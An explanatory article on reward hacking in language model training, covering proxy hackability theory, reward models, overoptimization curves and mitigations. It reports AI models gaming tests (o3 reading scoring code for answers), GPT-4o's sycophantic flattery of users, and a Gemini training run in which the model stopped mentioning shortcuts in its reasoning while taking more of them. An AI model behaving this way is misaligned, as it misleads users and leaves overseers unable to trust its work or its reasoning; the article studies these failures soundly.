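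A cleaning robot shows why the small changes in probability matter. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, the proxy is unhackable, because it never scores a plan above one that cleans more rooms. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. A policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else is worth 1 point to the owner and scores 1 on the proxy. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90% of the time, is worth 1.9 points to the owner on average but scores only 0.9 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

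The theorem has an exception that the paper's abstract leaves out. The abstract says that two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, but they are also unhackable if they rank policies identically, as when a proxy doubles every true reward. The theorem also does not cover every set of policies. For any finite set whose policies do not all behave alike, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not avoid the theorem, however, because such a set still contains an open set.

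The theorem also doesn't show that training will exploit every hackable proxy. It shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, which training may never come across. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. The definition of hackability even includes harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could earn a high true reward by solving climate change but never learns to.

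*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. Given a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under some initial policy, hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the initial policy earned. By this definition, choosing the best-scoring of 1,000 drafts is not hacking when the errors follow a bell curve, because the chosen draft's true quality of 2.3 is well above the average of 0. It would be hacking if the score had a fault that rewarded gibberish.

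### From human comparisons to a reward model

Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between two answers. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula for predicting the choice from the two scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the same squeezing function the cat classifier used, and the loss is still cross-entropy. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it.

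Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to B, and 80% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap in each pair is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so A scores 2.77 higher than C, and the formula predicts that 94% of people prefer A to C. That prediction can be wrong because some people may like C for its detail and others A for its brevity, and one number per answer cannot represent both tastes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces much of the trouble with reward models to this compression of many human aims into one number.

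The comparisons can also be misleading about what people ultimately want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A reward model trained only on her choice can end up rewarding vegetables for their own sake.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a small confusion of this kind can be disastrous in a simple environment. In a version with invented numbers, an agent waits 100 steps on average for a chance to work on a project. The agent loses 1 point for the single step of work, then earns 100 points for finishing the project and must wait again. Finishing projects yields about 1 point per step. Suppose the learned reward gives 5 points for the working step, because people tended to choose situations that led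 to a finished project. Under the learned reward, an agent that works forever without finishing collects 5 points per step, while one that finishes projects collects only about 1. Under the true reward, the agent that never finishes loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result. The proof covers only this environment, but they expect similar failures in others where the real reward is rare and the means to it are always available.

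Once a reward model exists, developers train the language model against it. The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually maximises

average score − β × KL distance from the starting model

The *KL distance* is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if training has changed nothing. The developers choose the number β, which sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from the starting model. A simpler method, *best-of-n sampling*, leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL distance is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

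### The first measured curves

Researchers had often noticed that training too hard against a reward model makes answers worse, but measuring the effect requires a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised language models against these. They could then check the gold score at every stage without collecting human judgments.

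The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL distance, two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is not the penalty in the training objective. The slope of the best-of-n formula is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. At d = 4 the gold score is 0.8, the same as at d = 1, which takes about six answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

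Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

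Regressional error cannot explain the fall, because it only makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form. For example, longer answers may nearly always be better in a reward model's training data, so the model learns to score them higher. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and at that length, adding more does not improve them.

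The gold model is itself a proxy. The experiment measures how much a small reward model differs from a large one, but not how much human labels differ from what people want, so the true value of the answers may have peaked earlier than the gold score. The researchers also doubt that their models were capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

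Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, and later work found the same pattern there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and found that win rates in such training follow the formula for reinforcement learning. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL distance, but a quadratic curve in d fit about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The effect of the number of comparisons is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this number without finding an explicit law for it.

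### Why agreement gets a high score

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it very *sycophantic*. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

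OpenAI had weaker evidence against the update than for it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model in a limited test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The account is good evidence of how OpenAI reached its decision, but weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy, since several changes went out together and the company did not publish a comparison with and without the ratings.

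Thumbs-up ratings have the same weakness as clicks. The user who rates an answer is also the person it flatters, and often cannot check whether it is right. Paid annotators show a similar tendency. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed human comparisons of answers and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

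Training can turn people's slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a model gives a frank answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and people prefer the flattering answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the flattering answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. The best solution to the objective with the KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

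| Penalty β | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 87% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% |

With a weak penalty, the model gives nearly everyone the flattering answer, although 40% of comparisons favoured the frank one. An accurate reward model does not prevent this, because it correctly predicts that the other 60% favoured flattery. The problem comes from the labels and how strongly the model is optimised against them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses this kind of training in economic terms and likewise concludes that it can amplify an error in the learned reward.

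Annotators also judge results by how they look. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to be holding the ball.

### Tests that a model can pass wrongly

For code and mathematics, developers can replace human opinion with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an answer to an equation matches the stored solution. Flattery does not improve the score, and the check can easily be repeated millions of times.

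A clear check can still be narrow. If a program is supposed to sort any list but the tests try only three particular lists, a program that stores those three in sorted order passes even though it cannot sort any others. In mathematics, a check of the final answer rewards a correct derivation and a lucky guess equally. Wang and colleagues warn that models trained this way may guess, or write out reasoning that did not lead to the answer. A computer-checked proof is much harder to fake because a program verifies every step. The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not express what people meant to prove.

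Hard tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 1 attempt out of 1,000 and finds a way to trick the tests in 1 out of 100. About ten of every eleven passing attempts are then tricks, and training reinforces all of them. If the model instead solved the task honestly half the time, only about 2% of passing attempts would be tricks.

Measured rates of cheating vary widely with the setting. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) at a broader set of mostly software tasks. The rate was probably higher in the research tasks because the model could read the scoring code. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster, but instead searched the computer's memory for the answer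 that the scoring code had already calculated.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely than earlier models to cheat during complex tasks. But evaluators can count only the cheating they detect, so a lower rate may not mean that the models cheat less. They can detect some of it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because models often mention a trick there before they use it.

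### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026 Google published evidence that training can make a model's written reasoning a worse source of information. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work on a new model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them.

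*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

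If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have grown from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On this estimate, the 61% fall in telltale words greatly overstates the fall in openly discussed shortcuts. The estimate is rough because the 26% refers to features of the solutions, not to a count of shortcuts.

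In a similar Google run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the view that penalising the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs. The mechanism probably does, because including the reasoning in a score turns it from a measure of the model's behaviour into a target, and the model can then score better by changing what it writes there.

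### What limits the damage

**Stopping early** is the simplest response to a curve that rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner. It did not raise the gold score the model could reach at a given distance from its starting point, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. The reward model's score keeps rising past the peak, so developers need a separate measure to know when to stop, such as new human ratings at regular intervals. If the labels themselves favour flattery, those ratings may still be rising when training should have ended. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a model in a controlled setting, and testing the model by other means before release.

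**Several scores** help if their errors are independent. If the average of four such scores is used to choose among 1,000 drafts, the chosen draft has an expected true value of 2.9, compared with 2.3 for one score. If all four scores have the same errors, the figure stays at 2.3. Gao and colleagues note that reward models tend to be substantially correlated, and models trained on the same comparisons will share any bias in them. A huge error in one score can also dominate the average. Using the lowest of the four scores would remove such an error, unless all four overrate the same draft. An extra score can also do harm, as in the GPT-4o update, where the ratings reduced the influence of a signal that had been working.

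**Fresh labels** address the extremal form. Developers collect comparisons of the model's current answers, retrain the reward model on them and continue training. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln(k) if the constants stay the same in each round. With β = 0.2, d = 5 and four rounds, the gain is 0.2 × 5 × 1.39 = 1.39. They did not test this, and the formula must fail for very large k. The gain also does not reduce the loss from regressional error. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, correcting a proxy with human feedback prevents a result worse than the starting policy, which is the less strict definition of hacking. Neither result helps if people keep preferring flattery, because fresh comparisons would contain the same preference. Wang and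 colleagues also warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots.

**Written grading criteria** replace the general question "Which answer is better?" with specific ones. For a user who plans to stop taking a prescribed drug, the criteria might be whether the answer names the main risk and whether it advises talking to a doctor. An answer then can't earn points just by praising the user. But a model can meet the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose, for example by inventing a source when one is required. Anything the criteria leave out earns no points. The grader is often another language model, and Wang and colleagues list grading by such criteria among the settings in which models exploit the evaluator's weaknesses. Criteria therefore work best when somebody can check each one against facts, as with a quotation or a calculation.

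Gans suggests keeping preferences out of training where possible. A model would learn accurate probabilities, and users would apply their own priorities afterwards. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a user should act whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the user's priorities change, only the threshold has to change. The mathematical case for this approach is strongest when aims are uncertain or differ between users, and it assumes that people can work out and apply the right rule. Gans shows that building preferences into the model can be better when people find the rule too demanding to work out and apply.
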